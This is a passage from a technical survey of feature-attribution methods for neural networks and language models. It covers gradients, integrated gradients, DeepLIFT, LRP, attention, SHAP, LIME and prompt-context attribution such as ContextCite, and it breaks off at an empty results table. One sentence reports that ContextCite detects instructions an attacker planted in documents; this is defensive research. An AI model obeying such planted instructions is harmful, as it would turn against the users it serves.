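The proof needs gradients, which a ReLU network lacks at its creases, where its slope changes abruptly. The proof still holds if the line from the baseline to the input crosses creases only at isolated points, but if the line runs along a crease, the scores can depend on how the function is written. For example, min(x1, x2) has a crease along the line from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input (1, 1). Software usually sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so writing the function as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) gives scores of (1, 0), while writing it as x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1) gives (0, 1). The line rarely runs along a crease when the inputs are continuous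 measurements.

Sundararajan and colleagues list several axioms, or required properties, that the method satisfies:

- Completeness, which implies the requirement that the plain gradient breaks.
- Dummy: a feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
- Implementation invariance, because the method uses only slopes of the function.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Together with the dummy axiom, this means that in a sum of one-feature functions, each feature scores as if its own function stood alone.
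- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) includes one more property, affine scale invariance. For example, recording temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius should not change the scores, provided that the model and the baseline are converted to match. Plain gradients fail this test because a slope depends on the unit, and gradient times input fails it because zero is a different temperature on each scale.

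These axioms do not single out integrated gradients, though they are often taken as proof that it is the right method. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the straight line is the only single path that satisfies symmetry, but that averaging over several paths yields other methods that satisfy the axioms, including Shapley values. In the running example, the Shapley split of (3/4, 1/4) and the integrated gradients split of (2/3, 1/3) both meet every axiom. The two methods can differ more, as with min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), where integrated gradients gives the whole output to x1 and Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, explain that some freedom always remains because there are as many unknown scores as features but only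 one output to account for.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points, at a cost of m forward and backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. With their formula, the running example gives:

| Steps | x1 | x2 | Total (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
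| 10 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 0.650 | 0.325 | 0.975 |
| 200 | 0.665 | 0.3325 | 0.9975 |

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends checking that the integrated gradients scores add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, and raising the number of steps m if they don't. The check takes little computation and is worth doing every time, but errors in different features can cancel and leave the total close to correct. It is safer to also double m and compare the scores feature by feature. When f(x) and f(x′) are nearly equal, a percentage error means little, and an absolute tolerance works better.

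The method's typical failure comes from the intermediate points on the line. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, and the midpoint between a zero vector and a word's vector represents no word. The network's gradients at such points count as much as its gradients near the real input. Taking more steps doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate along the same line more accurate.

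### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT runs the network twice, once on the input and once on the baseline, and records how much every unit changed between the two runs. It then works backward through those changes in a single pass. For a unit with input z and output h, the Rescale rule replaces the slope with a ratio of finite changes, called a multiplier:

- m = Δh / Δz

For the weighted sums between units, the multiplier is simply the weight. Multipliers combine along a route by multiplication and across routes by addition, just as slopes do. A feature's score is its total multiplier times its own change. (If Δz is close to zero, the software uses the ordinary slope to avoid dividing by a tiny number.)

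In network A, the hidden unit's input goes from 1 at the baseline to −0.5, and its output goes from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is (−1)/(−1.5) = 2/3. The weights before and after the unit are both −1, so each feature's total multiplier is (−1) · 2/3 · (−1) = 2/3, and the scores are 2/3 and 1/3. In network B, the first hidden unit's input and output both change by 1.5, so its multiplier is 1. The second unit's input goes from −1 to 0.5 and its output from 0 to 0.5, so its multiplier is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The network's output is the first unit minus the second, so each feature's total multiplier is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the scores are again 2/3 and 1/3.

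It's no accident that these scores match integrated gradients. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the Rescale rule amounts to integrated gradients applied separately at each layer. With one hidden layer and a linear output, the input to each hidden unit moves in a straight line as the features do, so the two methods must agree. With more layers they can differ, and DeepLIFT can then give different scores to networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed such a pair:

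- ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) )
- ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) )

The two networks have equal outputs for all inputs, including negative ones. At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both output 1, and integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for one and (2, −1) for the other. The chain rule is exact for slopes but not for the ratios of finite changes that DeepLIFT uses, so its scores depend on how the network divides the calculation into steps.

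The Rescale rule also handles interactions poorly. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a network computes min(x1, x2), and the rule gives all the credit to the smaller input. Their RevealCancel rule follows positive and negative changes separately at each unit and splits the credit equally in this case, as Shapley values do. They present DeepLIFT as a fast approximation to Shapley values, which is a fair description when someone has thousands of DNA sequences to score and hundreds of passes for each would take too long.

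### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts from the output itself instead of a difference from a baseline. It calls this quantity relevance and passes it back so that each unit divides what it receives among its inputs. Suppose unit j has incoming values a_i, weights w_ij and a total z_j that includes its bias. The ε-rule divides relevance in proportion to each input's part of the total:

- R_i = Σ_j [ a_i·w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) ] · R_j

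The small number ε prevents division by zero. A ReLU passes relevance through unchanged, and the share assigned to biases is not passed further back. The calculation takes one backward pass.

In ReLU networks with a negligible ε, the ε-rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, so it has the same blind spot. In network B, x1 and x2 receive relevance of 1 and 0.5 through the first hidden unit and −1 and −0.5 through the second, so both scores are zero. The output's relevance of 1 all goes to the second hidden unit's bias.

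Many applications of LRP to images use rules that avoid such cancellation. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) writes out a family called the αβ-rule, which treats inputs that pushed a unit up separately from inputs that pushed it down. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-contributions rule, which ignores downward pushes altogether:

- R_i = Σ_j [ (a_i·w_ij)⁺ / (Σ_k (a_k·w_kj)⁺ + b_j⁺) ] · R_j

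Here u⁺ means u if u is positive and 0 otherwise, and b_j is the unit's bias.

At (1, 0.5), network A computes its output as 1 − h, where the hidden value h is 0. The only positive contribution is the constant 1, so all the relevance goes to the bias and the inputs get (0, 0). Network B computes 1.5 − 0.5. The first hidden unit makes the only positive contribution, so it receives all the relevance. It passes that relevance back in proportion to its inputs, 1 and 0.5, which gives (2/3, 1/3).

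For the same input and output value, the rule gives a blank map for one network and a full map for the other. If the inputs can't be negative, as with pixel brightness, the two networks give the same output for every input, so the rule fails implementation invariance. If retraining a network changes its LRP map, the network may have learned to respond to something else, or it may compute the same outputs by different steps.

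In network A, the inputs matter by switching a unit off. LRP misses this effect because it follows only what is present in the calculation, whereas DeepLIFT detects it by comparing the unit with its baseline state, which was on. One could defend the rule because A and B do work differently inside, but nobody could tell from a blank heat map that a unit had been switched off.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives scores to regions of an image. It relies on a convolutional layer, usually the last one, in which the network slides filters over the picture. The layer holds a stack of coarse grids called channels, and each grid records where one filter responded. Write h_k(p) for the value of channel k at position p. The method has four steps:

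1. Run the network and keep the channel grids.
2. Compute the slope of the class score with respect to every cell in every grid.
3. Average the slopes within each channel to get a weight w_k.
4. Add up the grids, each multiplied by its weight, set negative totals to zero, and enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

The resulting map is ReLU( Σ_k w_k·h_k(p) ). Computing it takes one forward pass and a short part of a backward pass, which is less computation than a full gradient needs.

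Bau says that Grad-CAM lacks a simple theoretical justification and that people average the slopes because it works well in practice. Grad-CAM is easier to justify for the many image networks that average each channel over all positions and then apply a single linear layer. In these networks, the slopes within a channel are equal, so averaging them loses nothing, and before step 4 removes the negative totals, the map adds up to the class score minus the final bias. In other designs, averaging can erase evidence. Suppose a channel is active in only one of its four cells, and the slope is 3 in that cell and −1 in each of the others. The average is 0, so the channel adds nothing to the map, even though its only active cell raised the score.

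The map is also coarse. A typical last layer has a 7 by 7 grid for a picture 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers a 32-pixel square. Each cell responds to a much wider area than its square, so a bright patch may result from pixels outside it. Because the last step removes negative totals, the map can't show what counted against the class.

### Why attention weights are not attribution scores

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which contains something that looks like a ready-made heat map. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector, and repeatedly mixes the vectors. In each mixing step, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares queries with keys, turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the values:

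- A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)
- O = A·V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the dimension of each key. The weights in A determine how much each token's value contributes to the weighted sum.

An attention weight doesn't measure a token's contribution to the output, because it leaves out the value it multiplies. Suppose the rest of the network uses only one number from the weighted sum. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, they contribute 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with the lower weight contributes more. Above the first layer, each position also holds a mixture of many tokens, so a high weight on the position of "not" may have little to do with the word "not". Information also bypasses attention through other parts of the network. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) add in *AttnLRP* that the same attention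 weights are used for every possible next word, so they can't show why the model predicted one word over another.

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that the weights in recurrent text networks correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing words, and that very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights one prediction at a time, without checking whether training would ever produce such weights. When they trained whole networks to have different attention, the alternative weights were less useful for guiding a simpler model. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

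Both sides made valid points, but they were partly answering different questions. Attention weights describe a real step in the calculation and can help show how the network routes information. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results don't show that the weights measure how much each word mattered to the output.

Attention rollout, a 2020 method by Abnar and Zuidema, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace attention back to the input tokens. This accounts for the mixing of information across layers but still ignores the value vectors.

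### Adapting the methods to transformers

Gradient methods run on a language model without changes. The user picks one output token, computes the gradient of the model's output for that token with respect to the numbers in each input token's vector, and adds up the resulting scores within each vector to get one score per input token. Explaining a whole generated paragraph means repeating this for every token in it. The gradients of large transformers are very noisy, which lowers the quality of the scores.

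LRP needs new rules, because its standard ones assume weighted sums and simple activation functions. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions applied LRP only inside the attention blocks and skipped the blocks between them. AttnLRP covers the whole network, with three main additions:

- For a product of two quantities, such as an attention weight and a value, each gets half the relevance.
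- For the softmax, input x_i with weight s_i gets x_i·(R_i − s_i·Σ_j R_j). The remainder goes to a hidden constant, because a softmax outputs equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.
- For normalisation layers, which rescale each vector to a standard size, the rule treats the scale as fixed and passes relevance straight through. Without this, the layer's constant would absorb about 99% of the relevance.

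Achtibat and colleagues tested the result on LLaMA 2-7B, an open language model from 2023. They replaced tokens in order of score, once from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones.

| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
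| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Attention rollout did worse than random scores on both tasks. Integrated gradients did much worse than AttnLRP, despite having the better axioms. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues published in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the values. The gap between CP-LRP and AttnLRP was widest on Mixtral 8x7B, which also uses a softmax to choose which sub-networks handle each token. In a question-answering test, AttnLRP's top-scoring token was part of the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP.

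On a vision transformer, almost all of the improvement came from changing the rule for ordinary layers rather than the treatment of attention. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule, which favours positive contributions. AttnLRP, which treats attention differently, scored 6.19 with the γ-rule. Reporting only that LRP was used therefore omits a choice that can change the score substantially.

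### Whether to follow relevance through attention

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later proved that the rule AttnLRP uses for products in attention breaks implementation invariance. Its example is x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), which equals 24. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, halving the relevance at each multiplication gives scores of (6, 6, 12). If it computes x1·(x2·x3), the scores are (12, 6, 6). A single rule for the three-way product would give each input 8, as integrated gradients does from a zero baseline. The paper suggests a similar remedy, treating larger blocks of attention as one operation, but doesn't implement it.

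AttnLRP's scores for a trained network can depend on the order of multiplication, even when the function is the same. One test compared two versions of a small attention network for handwritten digits, which had the same weights and computed the same function but multiplied in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores.

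You et al. also compared several methods with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one token is removed. On short film reviews classified by BERT, a 2018 language model, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were about the same, at 0.26 and 0.25. The correlation for integrated gradients was close to zero on both sets of reviews.

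They use leave-one-out as the reference for true importance, but it is just another attribution method, with flaws of its own. In the running example, it gives x2 a score of 0. In the three-way product, it gives every input 24, for a total of 72 when the output is 24. When You and colleagues removed tokens in order of score, as Achtibat and colleagues had done, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews (0.83 against 0.79) and CP-LRP did slightly better on the long ones (6.75 against 6.36).

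Other recent results also support holding attention fixed in the backward pass. Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with "pullbacks", which treat attention weights, normalisation and smooth gates as constants and also soften the on-off switching of ReLUs. This improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons on two convolutional networks and one vision transformer. *Playing the Network Backward* describes gradients and the αβ-rule as strategies in a two-player game on the network, and derives new variants from this. One variant beat all the methods it was compared with at placing scores on the labelled object in a vision transformer. Using ordinary gradients through the attention blocks instead of fixed attention lowered the result from 0.711 to 0.624. However, this measure favours maps that highlight the object, and the network may have used the background.

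Holding attention fixed leaves out some of an input's influence, and these measures may not detect the omission. In the question "Where was she born?", the word "where" may matter mainly because it directs attention to a place name in the text. With attention held fixed, that influence gets no score. CP-LRP and pullbacks therefore explain the output given the attention weights, while AttnLRP tries to explain the weights as well. For questions about a prompt's instructions, AttnLRP's target seems the right one, even if its rules are questionable.

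Other proposals add to the rules or change how they are run. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the rules should also attribute relevance to position, since a transformer receives each token's position as well as its identity. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) runs AttnLRP as gradient times input with altered backward rules, so it needs only one backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) removes the need to write LRP rules for each architecture. Its software follows the graph of elementary operations that the training library already records, and distributes relevance at each operation after all the relevance from later operations has reached it.

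All the one-pass methods need little computation, which is a strong argument for them. Achtibat and colleagues calculate that the memory-saving form of AttnLRP takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Even a simple method that alters one token at a time needs a forward pass for every token, or 2,000 passes per explained word for a 2,000-token prompt. AttnLRP's backward pass also scores the units inside the network. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find the unit in Phi-1.5, a small language model, that was most relevant to completing "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". When they switched it off and strongly activated a unit associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This is one hand-picked case, but it shows that the units found with the scores affect the output.

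*Playing the Network Backward* lists newer uses of attribution inside language models, such as finding the attention heads that retrieve facts from the prompt and steering a model's output towards the evidence it was given. In these uses, a bad score changes what the model does as well as how people interpret it. The language models used to compare the methods are mainly BERT, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, all much weaker than those in use in late 2026. Outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on the strongest commercial models, because every gradient and propagation method needs the network's weights and internal values. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs has to compute scores by changing the inputs.

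## Computing scores by removing or altering inputs

These methods remove or alter input features and record how the network's output changes. They only require sending inputs to the network and reading its outputs, so they work on any model, with or without gradients, and networks that compute the same function get the same scores. The computation required depends mainly on how many times the network has to run. The methods also have to replace removed features with something, so the scores depend on the baseline or value function, and the altered inputs may be unlike any in training.

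With a baseline of (0, 0), the running example has four combinations of present and absent features:

| Features present | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x2 only | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Both | (1, 0.5) | 1 |

### Occlusion and in silico mutagenesis

Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, and scores it by how far the output falls:

- s_i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

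In the running example, the scores are (0.5, 0), which add up to only half of the output. The inputs sum to 1.5, but the output stops changing once their sum reaches 1, so the first half unit of any removal has no effect.

Occlusion needs d + 1 runs of the network for d features, so a grey square tried at 20 by 20 positions on a photograph takes 401 runs. It needs so few because it tests each feature only when all the others are present. Sarpong and Commey also describe a variant by Zintgraf and colleagues that fills in the removed patch by the conditional rule, which takes several runs per patch.

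In silico mutagenesis is the genomic form of occlusion. At each position in a DNA sequence, the software substitutes each of the three other bases and records the change in the network's output. A sequence of 1,000 bases takes 3,001 runs and gives three numbers per position, which people often average into one score. Every altered sequence is a possible piece of DNA, and each number is a prediction of a specific mutation's effect, which a laboratory could test. However, a substitution can create a new motif as well as destroy an old one, so a large score doesn't always mean that the original base mattered.

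### LIME

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random set of features removed, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Write z for a list of ones and zeros that records which features are present, and x_z for the corresponding altered input. LIME chooses the linear model g that minimises:

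- Σ_z π(z) · (f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1·z_1 + … + φ_d·z_d

Here π(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty that usually limits the number of features in the model. The coefficients φ_1 to φ_d are the scores.

The scores depend on how the copies are weighted, and the network doesn't determine which weighting is right. Suppose that in the running example each removed feature halves a copy's weight and there is no penalty. The best fit is then g = 0.22 + 0.67·z_1 + 0.17·z_2, which gives scores of (2/3, 1/6). With equal weights for all four copies, the scores are (0.75, 0.25). As more weight goes to the copies closest to the original, the scores approach (0.5, 0), the same as occlusion.

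The user chooses how many copies to make, often thousands, and each requires one run of the network. With too few copies, the scores vary noticeably between repeats. The scores also needn't add up to the change in output, and a linear model can't represent interactions between features. Comparing the fitted model's predictions with the network's outputs on fresh copies can reveal a poor fit, which means that the coefficients describe the network badly.

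Sarpong and Commey describe two methods related to LIME. MAPLE uses an ensemble of decision trees to select real training examples close to the input, then fits its linear model to them. Anchors searches for a rule instead of computing scores. For example, it might find a set of words that almost guarantees the same prediction whatever else the text contains.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value is the average amount a feature adds to the output when features arrive one at a time in random order. For feature i out of d features, with value function v, it is:

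- φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S without feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i.

In the running example, if x1 comes first, it adds 1 and x2 then adds 0. If x2 comes first, it adds 0.5 and x1 then adds 0.5. The averages are 0.75 for x1 and 0.25 for x2.

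Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that the Shapley value is the only way to divide the total that satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Integrated gradients satisfies axioms with the same names, but Shapley's axioms apply to the value function, which gives only the outputs for subsets of features. For example, symmetry means two features get equal scores if they add the same amount to every subset.

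The proof starts with value functions that equal 1 when every member of some group of features is present and 0 otherwise. Under the dummy axiom, features outside the group get 0, and by symmetry and completeness, its members share the 1 equally. Any value function that is zero with no features present is a weighted sum of these functions, so by linearity its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. In the running example, the sum is 1 × (x1 present) + 0.5 × (x2 present) − 0.5 × (both present). The last term is split equally between the two features, so x1 gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and x2 gets 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

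The axioms apply only after someone has chosen the value function. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that satisfying axioms like these doesn't ensure that the scores can be used to answer simple questions about a network's behaviour.

Exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features. For d features, that takes 2^d runs, which is about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. Filling in the absent features from 100 records instead of a single baseline multiplies the number of runs by up to 100. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features.

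### The SHAP approximations

Lundberg and Lee's SHAP is now a family of algorithms, and they don't all compute the same quantity.

| Method | Cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | About d runs per sampled order | Random error, which halves only when the number of orders quadruples |
| KernelSHAP | One run per sampled subset | Sampling error, and usually any dependence between features |
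| TreeSHAP | About T·L·D² steps for T trees with L leaves and depth D | Nothing, but it works only on decision trees |
| DeepSHAP | One backward pass per baseline | Exactness, in most networks |
| GradientSHAP | One backward pass per sampled point | It estimates integrated gradients averaged over baselines |

Permutation sampling adds features in random orders and averages the change in the model's output when each feature is added. In the running example, a single order gives scores of either (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). With 100 features, 1,000 orders take about 100,000 model runs.

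KernelSHAP fits a linear model as LIME does, but with a particular weight for a subset of k features:

- (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are present, so the fit must match the network exactly in those two cases. In the running example, this forces the constant to be 0 and the scores to add up to 1. The two remaining subsets have equal weight, and the best fit is (0.75, 0.25), which misses the network's output on each by 0.25. Lundberg and Lee proved that using all the subsets gives the exact Shapley values. In practice, the software samples a small fraction of them. Covert and Lee later worked out the resulting errors and proposed an unbiased version.

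DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP need the network's internal values. Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP as exact for ReLU networks with a single fixed baseline, but the running example is a counterexample. With one baseline, DeepSHAP is the same as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and gives (2/3, 1/3) instead of the exact (3/4, 1/4). GradientSHAP also gives (2/3, 1/3) with enough samples. A report of "SHAP values" for a neural network should therefore name the algorithm used.

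A method can also favour certain words or positions. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained the language models BERT and ModernBERT on sequences of 20 random tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. They then recorded which token was ranked highest by each of six methods, including LIME and Partition SHAP, which removes features in groups. The top tokens should have been spread evenly, but every method showed patterns that chance couldn't explain. Some of these patterns may come from the models, which can respond to a comma even when it carries no information about the label. But the methods disagreed about the same model, so Kamp and colleagues conclude that at least some of the bias comes from the methods.

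### Random and learned masks

RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, scores each feature by the network's average output over random masks that leave the feature visible. With equal chances of keeping and removing each feature, the running example gives (1, 0.75). Because these scores are average outputs rather than differences, even a feature with no effect on the output would get 0.625, the average over all four combinations. The scores are therefore meaningful only relative to each other. The method needs no gradients, but estimating an average for every pixel requires many masks.

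Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive a similar score differently. They build a function out of small blocks, choose a rule for scoring each block, and add up the scores. One version scores a feature by holding it at its actual value and averaging the output over all values of the other features. With inputs between 0 and 1, this gives (1, 0.875) in the running example. They keep linearity but give up completeness, which they consider too restrictive.

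Learned masks come from optimisation. Fong and Vedaldi search for a small region whose removal lowers the output as much as possible. Let m_i run from 0 (feature i untouched) to 1 (feature i fully replaced). The method minimises:

- f(masked input) + λ · Σ_i m_i + μ · (roughness of the mask)

The λ term penalizes the amount removed, and the μ term penalizes scattered pixels. The result can change abruptly with λ. In the running example, without the μ term, the best mask removes both features when λ is below 0.5 and nothing when λ is above 0.5. A follow-up method, Extremal Perturbations, fixes the size of the mask in advance. If the mask is limited to one feature, the method removes x1, because this lowers the output to 0.5, while removing x2 alone leaves it unchanged.

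Each step of the search for a mask runs the network, usually with a backward pass as well, because searching over thousands of pixels using only the outputs is slow. Learned masks therefore usually require access to the network's internals. Dabkowski and Gal avoided the search by training a second network to predict the mask, but the second network's mistakes are hard to spot. A mask shows a region that matters as a whole, but not how much each part contributes. If several regions would do equally well, the search may return only one.

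### Every method on the same input

| Method | Scores at (1, 0.5) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | How fast does the output change if a feature changes slightly? |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | What would each feature contribute if the slope here held all the way from zero? |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.2 | (0.04, 0.04) | How fast does the output change, on average, at nearby inputs? |
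| Integrated gradients | (0.67, 0.33) | What does each feature add if both move from the baseline together in a straight line? |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (0.67, 0.33) | How does the change in output divide if each unit splits its own change in proportion? |
| LRP, ε-rule | (0, 0) | What share of the output goes back to each input if biases keep their shares? |
| LRP, positive-contributions rule | (0, 0) in A, (0.67, 0.33) in B | What is that share if only upward pushes count? |
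| Occlusion | (0.5, 0) | How far does the output fall if one feature goes and the other stays? |
| LIME, halving weights | (0.67, 0.17) | Which linear model best fits the outputs near this input? |
| Shapley values, or KernelSHAP on all subsets | (0.75, 0.25) | What does each feature add, averaged over orders of arrival? |
| RISE | (1, 0.75) | What is the average output when this feature is present? |
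| Average over the other feature | (1, 0.875) | What is the output if this feature stays and the other could be anything from 0 to 1? |
| Extremal mask of one feature | (1, 0) | Removing which single feature lowers the output most? |

Each of these scores is correct for its own purpose. Occlusion's score of 0 for x2 shows whether dropping x2 would change the output. Dividing credit for the output requires scores that add up to 1, and either 0.33 or 0.25 is defensible for x2.

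The methods differ less when the network is simpler. At (0.3, 0.2), both small networks are linear all the way from the baseline, and gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME without a penalty and Shapley values all give (0.3, 0.2). Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a more general result. If a function depends on only one feature, any method that is complete, is linear and gives zero to unused features must give that feature the whole change in output. By linearity, these methods must agree on any sum of one-feature functions. So if integrated gradients and exact Shapley values use the same single baseline and still disagree, some features must interact.

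### Redundancy and interactions

Suppose a network reads two words and both are present. One version of the network outputs 1 if it finds either word, and another outputs 1 only if it finds both. With "absent" as the baseline, the scores are:

| Score | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

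When either word is enough, removing them one at a time makes both look useless. When both are needed, each removal loses the entire output, so the scores add up to 2. Shapley values have the right total in both cases but are identical, so they can't show which kind of network produced them. The interaction score can:

- v(both) − v(first word only) − v(second word only) + v(neither)

A negative interaction means the features are redundant, and a positive one means their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. In the running example, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.5.

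The Shapley-Taylor index extends Shapley values to groups of features. For pairs, it scores each feature by how much adding that feature alone to the baseline changes the output, then scores each pair's interaction separately. In the running example, x1 gets 1, x2 gets 0.5 and the pair gets −0.5, which again add up to 1. The number of groups makes the index hard to compute. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs, and testing every double mutation in a sequence of 1,000 bases would take about 4.5 million runs.

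In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that when a large group of features interacts strongly in a language model, smaller groups within it usually do too. They used this pattern to reduce the number of model runs needed. Their method runs the model on randomly masked copies of the input, trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. An earlier method, SPEX, needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features, and ProxySPEX matched its accuracy with about a tenth as many.

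Butler and colleagues also compared ProxySPEX with a lasso, which gives each feature a single score. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for masked inputs about 15% to 25% better, and removing the features it selected changed the output over 20% more than removing the lasso's. The lasso stopped improving after a certain number of runs because single scores can't represent interactions. These results are for inputs with about half of the features hidden, which are unlike ordinary text. ProxySPEX's explanations are also longer, since matching the full accuracy took about 200 interaction scores per input.

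### Which passages of a prompt mattered

Language models often answer questions from documents in the prompt, and a user may want to know which passages led to a statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that cause a statement from passages that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and says something false, the misread sentence caused the statement even though nothing in the documents supports it. Removing text can reveal such causes.

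ContextCite has four steps:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Delete each sentence with probability 1/2 and compute the probability p that the model would give its original response.
3. Repeat with different random deletions.
4. Fit a lasso that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from the sentences present, and use its coefficients as scores.

This method is essentially LIME with every altered prompt weighted equally. In one example, 32 altered prompts were enough to score 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would need 98 prompts, because most statements in a response depend on only a handful of sentences. The response stays fixed, so the model runs once per altered prompt and generates no new text. However, the method requires the probability of a given response, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

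To test accuracy, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how far the response's log-probability fell when they deleted the top-scoring sentences. They also computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. With 32 altered prompts, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on two small models. When an attacker had planted instructions in the documents, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

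Later methods mostly try to run faster or handle longer prompts. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by reusing calculations for unchanged text, testing large sections before the sentences inside them, and running a smaller model in place of the original. *TracLLM* (2025) searches long prompts for the passages responsible for an output. In one test, 94% of the passages it selected were correct (precision), and it found 77% of those it should have (recall). It is faster than calculating Shapley values but still slow.

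*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, which replaces most deletions with predictions of their effects. Some attention heads indicate more reliably than others which inputs matter, so AT2 learns how much to rely on each head by predicting the effects of deletions on 2,000 training examples. This training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Each new attribution then takes less than half the time of a single run and is about as accurate as one from a method that uses at least 32 runs. Including training, AT2 takes less computation than 32 runs per attribution once it has been used for roughly 2,000 attributions. It needs the model's attention weights, as does *AttnTrace* (2025), which uses them to trace passages and outperformed earlier tracing methods.

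Liaw, Mehta and colleagues proved in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026) that the number of runs needn't grow with the number of passages. Their algorithm estimates every leave-one-out score to within an error proportional to ε using on the order of √(log(1/ε)) / ε runs. The proof assumes that the model is "stable", which roughly means that the combined effects of groups of passages shrink quickly as the groups get larger. Each run also takes more computation than an ordinary one because it computes several orders of derivatives. They tested the algorithm on one prompt of 12 passages with a billion-parameter model, and say that deleting the passages one by one may be faster in that setting. The result is promising for prompts with thousands of passages, but nobody has yet shown that the algorithm is faster there.

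Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM with TokenShapley, which combines Shapley-style values with a nearest-neighbour search. Their results for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, were:

| Method | LDS, TyDiQA | LDS, HotpotQA | Top passage needed and enough | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
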